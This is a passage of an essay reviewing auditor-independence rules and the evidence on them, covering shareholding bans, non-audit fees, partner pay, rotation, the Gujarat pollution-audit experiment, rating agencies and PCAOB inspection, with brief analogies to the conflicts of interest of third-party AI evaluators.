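- a procedure for staff who are negotiating a job with a client

In June 2000, the SEC had also offered the large firms a voluntary review of their past holdings, supervised by independent lawyers. Firms that took part were protected from enforcement over all but the most serious violations.

Two years later, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, published its *Report on the Independence Quality Control Systems of the Four Reviewed Firms* (2002), which covered the four largest firms. It found that the forbidden lists and tracking software accounted for a major share of what the firms spent on complying with the independence rules. The reviewers thought the software gave only some assurance on its own and worked much better if the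 firm also audited people's investments and punished violations. The four firms paid for the review, and the reviewers included seven retired partners from three of them, though none was on the team that reviewed their former firm.

Someone determined to cheat can still get past these systems. Thomas Flanagan, a vice chairman of Deloitte, repeatedly traded in the shares of the firm's audit clients in the 2000s and hid the trades from its tracking system. The SEC sued him in 2010 for insider trading and breaking the independence rules, and he later went to prison. Tracking software can catch a forgotten fund or a spouse's purchase if someone enters it, but investigators have to find undeclared brokerage accounts.

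### The changes of 2020 and the current review

The SEC loosened the rule again in 2020, effective June 2021, but kept the ban on direct investments by covered persons. It added the exemption for older student loans and narrowed which related companies count as part of the client. Any company under the same owner as the client used to count, but now a sister company counts only if it and the client are both material to the owner. This matters most when a private equity fund owns dozens of unrelated businesses, since the old rule could stop an auditor from investing in one because the firm audited another.

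The SEC said it made the changes because the old text covered relationships unlikely to threaten an auditor's objectivity. Two of the five commissioners, Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, objected that the changes gave auditors too much discretion. They had a point, because under a materiality test the accounting firm makes the first decision about whether its own tie matters, which a limit of zero avoids.

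The rules are under review again. The CAQ, which represents the audit profession, reported in *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, plans to update the official guidance, then align the audit regulator's standards with the SEC's, and then possibly revise the SEC's own rules. He does not expect a proposal before 2027. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, quoted him denying that the SEC wants weaker standards. But Hohl took seriously one company's complaint that the restrictions left it no choice of auditor. Large multinationals can use only the biggest accounting firms, and each forbidden tie can rule one out.

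The audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has written a new standard for accounting firms' quality control systems. It takes effect on 15 December, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026). Hohl expects inspections based on the standard to be tougher on firms.

### Does the ban reduce bias?

There is very little direct evidence of the ban's effect. Researchers would need to compare audits by people who owned the client's shares with similar audits by people who did not, but the ban has removed nearly all of the first group. Those who remain have either made a mistake or are hiding something, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary auditors would behave if they could own shares openly.

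PwC's 60 people were the most promising group to study, since the firm knew who they were and which clients they had worked on. Even so, a careful comparison might have found no sign of bias. Nobody knew the size of the stakes, and people can hardly be biased by shares they have forgotten or never knew a spouse owned. Such a result would be weak evidence about an employee who knows exactly how many shares she has and checks the price every day.

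The narrowing of the ban in 2001 is a weak test of whether owning shares in clients affects audit quality. It allowed many partners to buy shares that had been off limits, but those partners were the ones furthest from the audits. The Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also followed within eighteen months, so it would be very hard to attribute any change in quality to shareholdings.

Laboratory experiments give only indirect evidence about the ban. In the E-Settle experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents were biased even when they were paid a flat fee. If auditors resemble those agents, a ban on shares leaves in place the bias that comes from working for the client.

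The case for the ban therefore rests mostly on common sense and on how owning a client's shares would look. The ban costs auditors little, because they can invest in thousands of other companies and their firms pay them in cash, so it can be worth having even on weak evidence. Safety staff receive much of their pay in their employers' equity, so a similar ban would cost them far more, and the auditors' experience cannot show how much bias it would remove.

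## Audit fees, consulting work and partner pay

An auditor who owns no shares in a client can still lose money by criticising its accounts, because the client pays the audit fee and can choose another firm. US regulators have kept this arrangement but restricted what else a client may buy from its auditor and how accounting firms may pay the partners who run audits.

Researchers know much more about the effects of fees than about shareholdings, because auditors kept selling consulting and tax work to their clients, and American companies have had to publish what they pay for it since 2001.

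### DeAngelo's model of audit quality

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both find a material error in a company's accounts and report it. That is the chance of finding the error, which depends on the auditor's competence, multiplied by the chance of reporting it once found, which depends on the auditor's independence. The figures below are invented.

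| Auditor's position | Finds a material error | Reports an error it has found | Finds and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little to lose | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Afraid of losing the client | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Sells the client consulting | 90% | 80% | 72% |

An auditor that sells consulting may learn enough about the client's business to find more errors, but it also has more to lose by reporting them. These effects cancel out in the table, so a researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that consulting was harmless, even though the auditor now fails to report 20% of the errors it finds instead of 10%. The model may understate the damage. If a stake biases how people read evidence, as the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest, the auditor is also less likely to find errors.

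The pressure on auditors not to report errors comes from the profits they expect to earn by keeping the client. Suppose a firm spends $1.3 million on its first audit of a company, because its staff have to learn the business, and $1 million a year after that. It charges $1.1 million every year, so it loses $200,000 in the first year and then earns $100,000 a year. A rival would have the same learning costs, and the client would have the trouble of changing auditors, so the first firm can keep charging more than the work costs. Economists call these later profits quasi-rents. If the firm expects to keep the client for another eight years, it has $800,000 to lose by reporting an error that leads the client to dismiss it.

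Staying silent can also cost the firm money, because other clients may leave if the error comes to light. Suppose the firm has 50 other clients, each also worth $800,000 in future profits, and a scandal would drive away a quarter of them. The firm would then lose $10 million. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost of silence is $1 million, which is more than the $800,000 the firm stands to lose by reporting. A firm with only five other clients would have an expected cost of $100,000 and would do better to keep quiet. DeAngelo concluded that larger accounting firms should be more independent. But if the large firm also earned $150,000 a year from consulting for the client, it would stand to lose $2 million by reporting, which is more than the $1 million expected cost of silence.

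An AI evaluator has few possible clients, so it resembles the small firm in this example. Leniency may also improve its reputation among developers, unless they want evaluators whom outsiders trust.

Large accounting firms are less diversified than they look, because local offices win the clients and sign the audit opinions. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter*, studied 6,747 American companies audited by 499 offices of the largest firms in 1996. Measured by the sales of the companies audited, no client made up as much as 0.2% of a firm's national business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's business. Australian guidance at the time suggested that an office should get no more than about 15% of its fees from one client. Some proposals for AI auditors include a similar revenue limit.

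Reynolds and Francis found that audit offices were stricter with their most important clients, although they had expected that offices might be more lenient. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, clients that were large for their office were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. The researchers suggest that this is because a bad audit of a prominent client does more damage to an office's reputation and brings bigger lawsuits. Companies did not yet publish what they paid their auditors, so the researchers had to estimate each client's importance from its sales, and the study provides little evidence about consulting. Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC while the agency was deciding whether to restrict consulting.

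### Limits on services and fees

The SEC's rule now lists ten kinds of non-audit service that auditors may not sell to their audit clients. Five of them would leave auditors checking their own work: bookkeeping, designing or running financial computer systems, valuing assets, actuarial calculations and internal audit. The rule allows these five only if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not cover their results.

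Auditors also may not make management decisions for a client or recruit its executives. The remaining bans cover legal services, investment banking and broking, and expert evidence for the client in a lawsuit or regulatory case. An auditor who had defended a client's accounts in court would find it awkward to object to them later.

Auditors may do tax work for the companies they audit, but the client's audit committee, a group of its directors, must approve this and other permitted services in advance. The exception is small jobs that the company did not at first recognise as non-audit work.

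A separate ban covers contingent fees, which depend on a result. Suppose an accounting firm devises a tax scheme for an audit client in return for 20% of the tax saved, and the scheme appears to save $10 million. The firm earns $2 million if the saving is genuine, but as auditor it must also judge whether the tax figure in the client's accounts is right. The ban applies to every service the firm sells to the client, including those otherwise permitted. An AI evaluator would have the same conflict of interest if a developer paid it a bonus for clearing a model by the planned release date.

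Audit partners may not be paid for selling a client anything other than audits and closely related reviews. Without this ban, the partner who has to confront the client's finance chief about the accounts might also hope to sell that person a consulting contract. But a firm may still pay partners more for winning or keeping a large audit client, and partners may still receive consulting profits through their share of the whole firm's earnings. Accounting firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five listed audit clients are exempt.

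The European Union also limits the amount of consulting. Its 2014 regulation bans some services and caps fees for the rest (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023, *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality*). An auditor's non-audit fees from a listed company, bank or insurer may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee from that client over the previous three years. A client that paid €1 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million for its last three audits could therefore buy up to €770,000 of permitted non-audit work from its auditor.

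If Enron had paid about $25 million a year for its audits, the cap would have cut Andersen's $27 million of other fees to $17.5 million. Andersen would still have earned $42.5 million a year from Enron, so it would still have had good reason to keep the client. The European Commission originally proposed barring large audit firms with many such clients from selling any non-audit services. Britain has since gone further than the EU by limiting auditors of these companies to audit-related work and reports that the law requires. It also told its four largest accounting firms to run their audit practices separately from their other businesses by June 2024.

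### Consulting fees and flattering profits

When the SEC wrote its rules in 2000, it relied on data suggesting that only about a quarter of audit clients bought other services from their auditors. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* looked at the first published fees, from 3,074 non-financial companies that disclosed them between February and June 2001. More than 95% bought other services from their auditors, and these services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor.

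In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used this sample to look for signs that managers had adjusted their companies' profits. One sign is a profit that exactly meets analysts' forecasts or beats them by a cent per share, since managers who are slightly short have a reason to adjust profits upward. They ranked companies by the share of their auditor's fees that came from non-audit work. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top raised a typical company's chance of meeting or just beating the forecast by 8%.

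They also measured discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow, and include sales that customers have not yet paid for. If a company reports a profit of $100 million and takes in $70 million in cash, its accruals are $30 million. If a statistical model predicts $20 million for a company of that kind, researchers call the other $10 million discretionary. Companies that bought more non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals, while those that paid higher audit fees had smaller ones. The second result is hard to explain if any large fee makes an auditor lenient.

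A third test, which looked for companies reporting slightly higher profits than the year before, found no link with non-audit fees. Nelson attributed this to investors at the time caring more about forecasts. That explanation is plausible, but she offered it after seeing the result.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged these findings in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence*. They adjusted accruals for each company's performance, because a company whose business is changing quickly can have unusual accruals without manipulating anything, and may also need more consultants. After this adjustment, companies paying high non-audit fees still had larger discretionary accruals when the researchers counted profit-raising and profit-lowering accruals together, but they did not have larger profit-raising accruals. The researchers also found no statistically significant link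 between fees and meeting forecasts.

A lenient auditor would mostly let managers overstate profits, so the result for profit-raising accruals weakens Frankel and colleagues' case considerably. It does not refute their case, because managers sometimes understate profits in a good year to save them for a bad one. Neither paper could observe an auditor giving in to a client. Much of the behaviour they measured was also legal, so an auditor had limited grounds to object to it.

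### Warnings and corrections

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's warning that a company may not survive the next year. The auditor decides whether to issue one, and the client usually wants to avoid it, partly because lenders may refuse new credit after seeing it. These opinions are therefore better evidence of the auditor's behaviour than the company's profits are.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence*, found that auditors earning high non-audit fees were no less likely to issue going-concern warnings. Audit fees and total fees made no significant difference either. The result held when they used fees above the level a company would normally pay, and when they allowed for fees and opinions influencing each other. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, a study of financially stressed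 manufacturers, also found no link with non-audit fees. It did find that companies that paid more for their audits were more likely to receive a warning, perhaps because auditors do more work on companies in trouble.

Quick and colleagues list 19 studies of fees and going-concern warnings. Ten found no link, four found fewer warnings where non-audit fees were higher, and the other five had results that varied with the service, the auditor or the period. The five studies of bankrupt companies are the most informative, because a missing warning is clearly a mistake only if the company then fails. One found fewer warnings where non-audit fees were high, and three found no difference. In the fifth, auditors who sold tax services were more likely to have warned investors. However, samples of bankrupt companies are small, so these studies could have missed a moderate effect.

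Two other papers are less reassuring. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, found that high non-audit fees reduced the proportion of going-concern opinions around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, were also higher then. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors with higher non-audit fees issued fewer warnings to distressed clients. Some of those clients may not have needed a warning, since consultants can help a company recover and give its auditor good reasons to expect that it will.

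Restatements avoid part of this ambiguity, because they show that an auditor approved accounts that were wrong. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared restatements with the fees companies paid their auditors for different kinds of work. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer restatements, while those that bought unspecified services had more. Fees for designing financial computer systems and for internal audit were not significantly related to restatements, although Congress had banned auditors from selling clients both services. This result counts against the ban, but a company restates its accounts only if someone finds the error, and an auditor who helped build the accounting system may be slow to look for faults in it.

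### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from how researchers measure audit quality. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, reports that individual investors associate good audits with competent auditors, whereas professionals associate them with following auditing standards. It also checks the usual measures against allegations by the SEC and private law firms, and restatements performed best. Accruals are much more common than restatements, so researchers can use them to study thousands of companies at once, but they are a poor guide to what the auditor did.

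Measures of audit quality can give very different results. The head of the American audit regulator called a 46% rate of deficiencies in inspected audits "unacceptably high". Yet *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that audit opinions were extraordinarily accurate. It estimated that losses in market value around disclosures of material restatements averaged only about 0.025% of the market's value a year. Both findings could be right, because an auditor can do too little checking on accounts that happen to be correct. But undiscovered errors would make the opinions look more accurate than they are.

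Companies also choose how much consulting to buy. During a merger, a company may need tax advice, new software and difficult accounting estimates, and could later restate its accounts even if its auditor was fully independent. Well-run companies may buy tax advice because they want to get their taxes right, which would make the auditor's tax work look more useful than it is. Researchers can control statistically only for differences they can measure.

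The third difficulty is that auditors can learn about a client by consulting for it. Researchers can separate this benefit from the conflict of interest by studying consulting work the auditor has not yet sold. An auditor cannot have learned anything from next year's contract that helps with this year's audit, but may raise fewer objections in the hope of winning it. Quick and colleagues report that Causholli and co-authors (2014) used this approach with American data. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies that went on to buy more non-audit services showed more signs of adjusted profits, but after the Act they did not. The same study found no effect on going-concern opinions or restatements. The profit result is some of the better evidence that consulting once compromised auditors, and it is consistent with the reforms having helped. The Act also introduced inspections and harsher penalties,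 though, so the change cannot be attributed to the service bans alone.

The hope of future work could affect an AI evaluator in the same way. An evaluator that advises a developer on fixing its safeguards would probably understand the model better, which might improve the next evaluation. But it would also be assessing its own advice, and might be hoping for another contract.

### What the reviews conclude

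Francis (2006) reviewed 40 years of research in *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services* and found "no smoking gun evidence" connecting non-audit services with audit failures. In 2023, Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies. Most had found no significant effect on audit quality, although British studies more often found harm, and several studies found that tax work improved quality. They concluded that protecting actual audit quality does not justify restricting non-audit services.

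That conclusion is too strong. With measures this noisy, failing to find a significant effect is weak evidence that there is none. Most of the research also comes from periods when regulators had already banned some services, so it cannot show what would happen if auditors could sell all of them again. An average across thousands of companies could also hide a rare disaster on the scale of Enron. However, Quick and colleagues point out that journals prefer to publish significant results, so the published studies may exaggerate any harm.

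Both reviews found clearer evidence that consulting damages independence in appearance. In many studies, share prices responded less to a company's reported profits when its auditor earned high non-audit fees, as if investors trusted the figures less. Shareholders were also more likely to vote against reappointing such an auditor. Investors may partly have been reacting to the company's need for consultants. They also did not always react to high non-audit fees. When Andersen's reputation collapsed, the share prices of its clients with high non-audit fees fell no further than those of its other clients.

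Quick and colleagues therefore support banning particular services to maintain investors' trust, but think banning all non-audit work would be unnecessarily strict. They also suggest that regulators could try to reassure the public instead. That would be risky if the public's concerns were justified.

Restricting consulting also does not limit the audit fee. Hoitash, Markelevich and Barragato (2007), in *Auditor fees and audit quality*, found that American companies that paid their auditors unusually high total fees had lower-quality accruals in every year from 2000 to 2003. They warned that restricting non-audit services might not be enough to stop auditors depending on their clients. Frankel and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for audit fees alone, so the question is far from settled. But an auditor who gives up $1 million of consulting and charges the same client $1 million more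 for the audit still has as much revenue to lose.

### How accounting firms pay their partners

A partner's fear of losing a client depends partly on how the firm divides its profits. Suppose a firm loses a client that brings in €500,000 of profit a year. Each partner loses €100,000 a year if five partners in one office share profits equally, but only €1,000 if 500 partners across the country do. Proposals to assign auditors to companies and pay the auditors from a common pool are based on similar reasoning.

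German accounting firms must publish details of their pay policies. *Are Audit Firms' Compensation Policies Associated with Audit Quality* (Ernstberger, Koch and colleagues, 2020) compared these policies with common measures of audit quality. Quality was lower at firms where partners shared profits in a small pool and at firms where more of their pay varied from year to year. There was some evidence that quality was lowest at firms with both features. These patterns were stronger at medium-sized firms. Ernstberger and colleagues suggest that these firms have too many partners for them to monitor one another but are too small to have sophisticated central checks.

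Firms that also judged individual partners on something other than profit showed less of the problem. The study can't establish that pay caused the differences, because a firm that cares about quality may both choose cautious pay policies and train its staff better. It also relies on the same imperfect measures of quality as the research on fees. Still, its results fit DeAngelo's account, and an accounting firm could act on them without giving up clients.

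A large profit pool could not protect AI safety staff in the same way. An accounting firm's national pool includes profits from thousands of other clients, but a developer's profits come largely from the models its safety staff assess. Sharing those profits among more employees would do little to reduce the pay that safety staff could lose by giving an unfavorable verdict.

Dutch audit firms have tried to deter bad audits by penalizing the partners responsible. NTU's *Restoring Trust* (2026) describes a study of internal policies and the records of individual partners at the eight largest firms between 2007 and 2017. In 2007, some of the firms had no formal system for assessing partners. By 2017, all eight were reducing partners' pay for poor-quality work, and at several, a partner who fell below a minimum standard could not receive a high overall rating, however much business they brought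 in. Partners with poor records became more likely to be demoted or dismissed. Some firms also introduced clawbacks, which let them recover past pay when a failure comes to light.

The records show that firms changed how they treated partners. However, *Three essays on institutional conditions that enable audit quality* (2024), a doctoral dissertation from Amsterdam, found little evidence that the Dutch clawback improved audits. Partners had mainly protected their pay by taking less risk. If that meant avoiding troubled companies, the clawback may have driven careful auditors away from the clients that most needed them.

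Audit firms have also been slow to adopt the clawback. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, reported in *Quality as a source of an appropriate remuneration policy* that most of the firms it reviewed had adequate or better pay policies. But they had not yet fully adopted the clawback or the profession's rule that management board pay should not depend on profit.

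## Who hires, rotates and inspects the auditor

Limits on fees and partner pay leave clients free to choose their auditors. Other US rules give that choice to independent directors, require a new lead partner every five years, make auditors wait before taking senior finance jobs at their clients, and require inspections of their work. The most direct evidence on changing the relationship between auditors and clients comes from India, where researchers stopped factories from choosing or paying their own pollution auditors.

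### Hiring by an audit committee

Before 2002, the executives who prepared a company's accounts often chose the auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave that decision to the audit committee, whose members must be directors who do not work for the company or take consulting fees from it. The committee hires the auditor, sets the fee and settles disagreements between the auditor and the managers. The SEC requires the committee to approve both the audit and the auditor's other services in advance.

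An auditor who argues with the finance chief should therefore have less reason to fear dismissal. But the committee's members can own shares in the company, and they depend on its managers for much of what they know about the audit. Experienced auditors interviewed for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, 2010) said that committees had become more active and expert, but that managers often still strongly influenced the choice of auditor.

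Some committee members may also know little about how well their auditor performs. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem* quotes a participant at a discussion who said he has to ask for his auditor's inspection reports. He wanted firms to be required to give these reports to audit committees every year.

### Rotating partners and firms

The SEC's rule limits the lead partner, and the second partner who reviews the audit, to five consecutive years with a client, after which they must stay off that audit for five years. Other senior partners on the audit may serve for seven years and must then take two off. The small firms exempt from the limits on partner pay are also exempt from rotation, but only if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, reviews their audits of listed companies at least every three years.

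Rotation could interrupt the gradual slide that Moore and colleagues call moral seduction. A partner who did not approve last year's doubtful accounting can object to it this year without admitting a mistake. But the new partner works for the same firm, which approved the accounting and still wants to keep the client.

The evidence on partner rotation is mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), used Chinese data on the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts, and found that these were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Departing partners may be more careful when they know that a successor will soon read their files. In the United States, Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), found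 no decline in audit quality over a partner's five-year term and little sign that a new partner improved it. American audits are already inspected regularly, so rotation may add less there.

The European Union goes further and makes listed companies, banks and insurers change their whole audit firm, normally after 10 years. Member states can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The old firm cannot audit the company again for four years.

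In the earlier example based on DeAngelo's model, an auditor that expected to keep its client for eight more years had $800,000 to lose. With only two years left before a compulsory change, it would have $200,000 to lose. But each new firm would have to learn the client's business, which costs money. A firm nearing the end of its term may also hope to sell the client consulting afterward, which gives it a new reason to be lenient.

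Italy required companies to change audit firms long before the EU did. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015) that Italian companies' accounts looked less reliable in the first three years after a forced change than later. That fits the idea that new auditors miss things, although the study had to use the same imperfect measures of quality as the research on fees. Three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory firm rotation in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

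### Auditors who join their clients

An auditor who hopes to be hired by a client has a reason to please its managers. Once hired, the former auditor knows how the audit team plans its tests, and the team may be reluctant to challenge an old colleague. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had worked for Andersen, the company's auditor.

Under the US rule, an accounting firm loses its independence if a recent member of its audit team takes a job with influence over the listed company's accounts, including chief executive, finance chief, controller or director. The company would therefore have to find another auditor or another recruit. The person must have been off the audit team for a full year before the start of the audit for the year in which they are hired. If a company publishes its accounts every 1 March and a manager last works on its audit in April 2026, she could not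 become its finance chief until the start of 2028, about twenty months later.

People who spent ten hours or less on the audit are exempt from the restriction, unless they were the lead or reviewing partner. The audit committee can also allow a hire in an emergency. Former auditors must give up any influence over their old firm and any pension that depends on its profits. The rules don't stop auditors from hoping for a job with a client, but anyone negotiating for one must tell the firm, which must immediately take them off the audit and review their work.

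Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, found that companies with a former partner of their auditor as an executive or director had larger unexplained accruals than other companies and were more likely to just meet analysts' forecasts. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005), in *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality*, found no sign that companies that hired finance executives from their auditors adjusted their profits more. Even the first result does not establish that the hires caused these differences, because companies with difficult accounts may be especially keen to hire someone who already understands them. Neither study tested the one-year gap.

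### The Gujarat experiment

These rules make auditors less dependent on their clients, but the client's directors still choose the auditor and the client still pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat in which the client neither chose nor paid the auditor.

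Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would often have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, and some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

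The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants into a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, on average 24,000 rupees | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
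| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers based auditors' pay on the gap between the two sets of readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000. Late in that year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

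Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of the rechecked readings as within the legal limits, but only 56% were. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, but only 19% were actually in that range. A reading just under the limit makes a plant appear legal without being suspiciously low.

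The reformed system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 to about five in every 100 readings. For chimney particles, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Pollution also fell at the reformed plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants were most at risk from an honest report, since the regulator usually threatened to close plants, or cut off their power or water, only when they were far over the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain because capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves it, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

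### Which parts of the reform worked

Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the rechecks all began together, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depended on one another. If nobody was checking, auditors could have kept the higher fee without doing more work. Rechecks would have been less effective if plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient. An assigned auditor on the old fee could not have afforded to take all the measurements.

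The accuracy bonus began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. The other plants showed no such jump. The researchers take this as evidence that the bonus made reports more accurate, but acknowledge that its timing was not randomized.

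There are other possible explanations. The researchers reassigned auditors at the start of that year, so many plants may have had a new auditor as well as a new pay scheme. Pollution may also vary with the seasons. The flat line at the plants in the old system does not rule this out, because invented readings might not show a seasonal pattern that accurate readings would.

Rechecks alone may have made auditors report more accurately, though the researchers call the evidence tentative. Auditors had not expected rechecks at plants in the old system. After colleges remeasured one of these plants, the auditors who had been rechecked there began to report more accurately at other plants in that system.

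There is stronger evidence that the reform did not simply attract better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the reformed system than at one under the ordinary system. A stricter comparison, using only readings that the colleges had rechecked, gave a result in the same direction but was less certain.

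The old system already required plants to change audit firms after three years, compared with ten in Europe, and dishonest auditors could lose their licences. Neither rule made reports honest while plants could choose the next auditor and the regulator rarely checked the reports. This is evidence against relying on rotation alone, at least where enforcement is weak.

Many of these auditors were making up numbers, so the experiment mainly tested a cure for corruption and is less informative about unconscious bias. It also helped that a college could measure the same chimney again. Accountants must wait a long time to check a manager's estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. A second team can rerun many tests of an AI model, but it has no instrument for measuring whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

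Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They suggest that financial auditors would need assignments longer than a year, because learning a client's books is expensive. They also warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### When credit rating agencies began charging issuers

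Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once earned their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For about four years, bond issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, often for rating the same bonds.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this difference in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012) to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were still paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's. The rise came among bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker.

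Using Moody's as a benchmark largely rules out the possibility that bonds became safer, since that should have raised both agencies' ratings. But S&P's higher ratings were not necessarily worse, because S&P might have been too harsh before, or issuers might have shared more information once they were customers. Bias explains the pattern among bonds with more at stake better than either of those possibilities, but the evidence comes from a single pricing change at one agency.

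Duflo and colleagues mention two other studies that support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades.

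### Inspection by the PCAOB

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 as a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision. Companies and brokers must pay a levy to fund it, so an auditor's client cannot withdraw its funding if it dislikes an inspection. The SEC appoints the board's members, and the board's standards and budget need SEC approval, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback*.

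An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a US-listed company. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audits, and can fine auditors or bar them from this work. It inspects firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit between one and 100. In 2023, only 14 of more than 1,600 registered firms were above the 100-company threshold, according to the SEC's *Modernizing Audit Firm Quality Control Standards*.

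Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, and they examine the hardest parts of the auditor's work. They also test the firm's quality controls. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in audits, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within twelve months. This gives firms a reason to improve, but investors may never learn about a serious weakness.

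The evidence for inspection is better than the evidence for rotation. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms had worse records than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning from the next auditor. Inspection probably drove out some weak auditors, but the Act imposed other costs at the same time. Their 2017 paper on audits of companies' internal controls found that auditors whom inspectors had criticized more became more willing to report weak controls at clients whose accounts contained errors.

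Some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of US-listed companies in those countries with auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of adjusted profits. These differences did not exist before inspections began, which makes long-standing differences between the countries' auditors a less likely explanation, though other changes in those countries could have contributed.

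Inspection reports have been less useful to the companies that buy audits. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Lennox and Pittman found no sign that clients used the reports to judge an audit firm's quality. This is consistent with the other results, because fear of inspection can make an auditor work harder even if clients never read the report.

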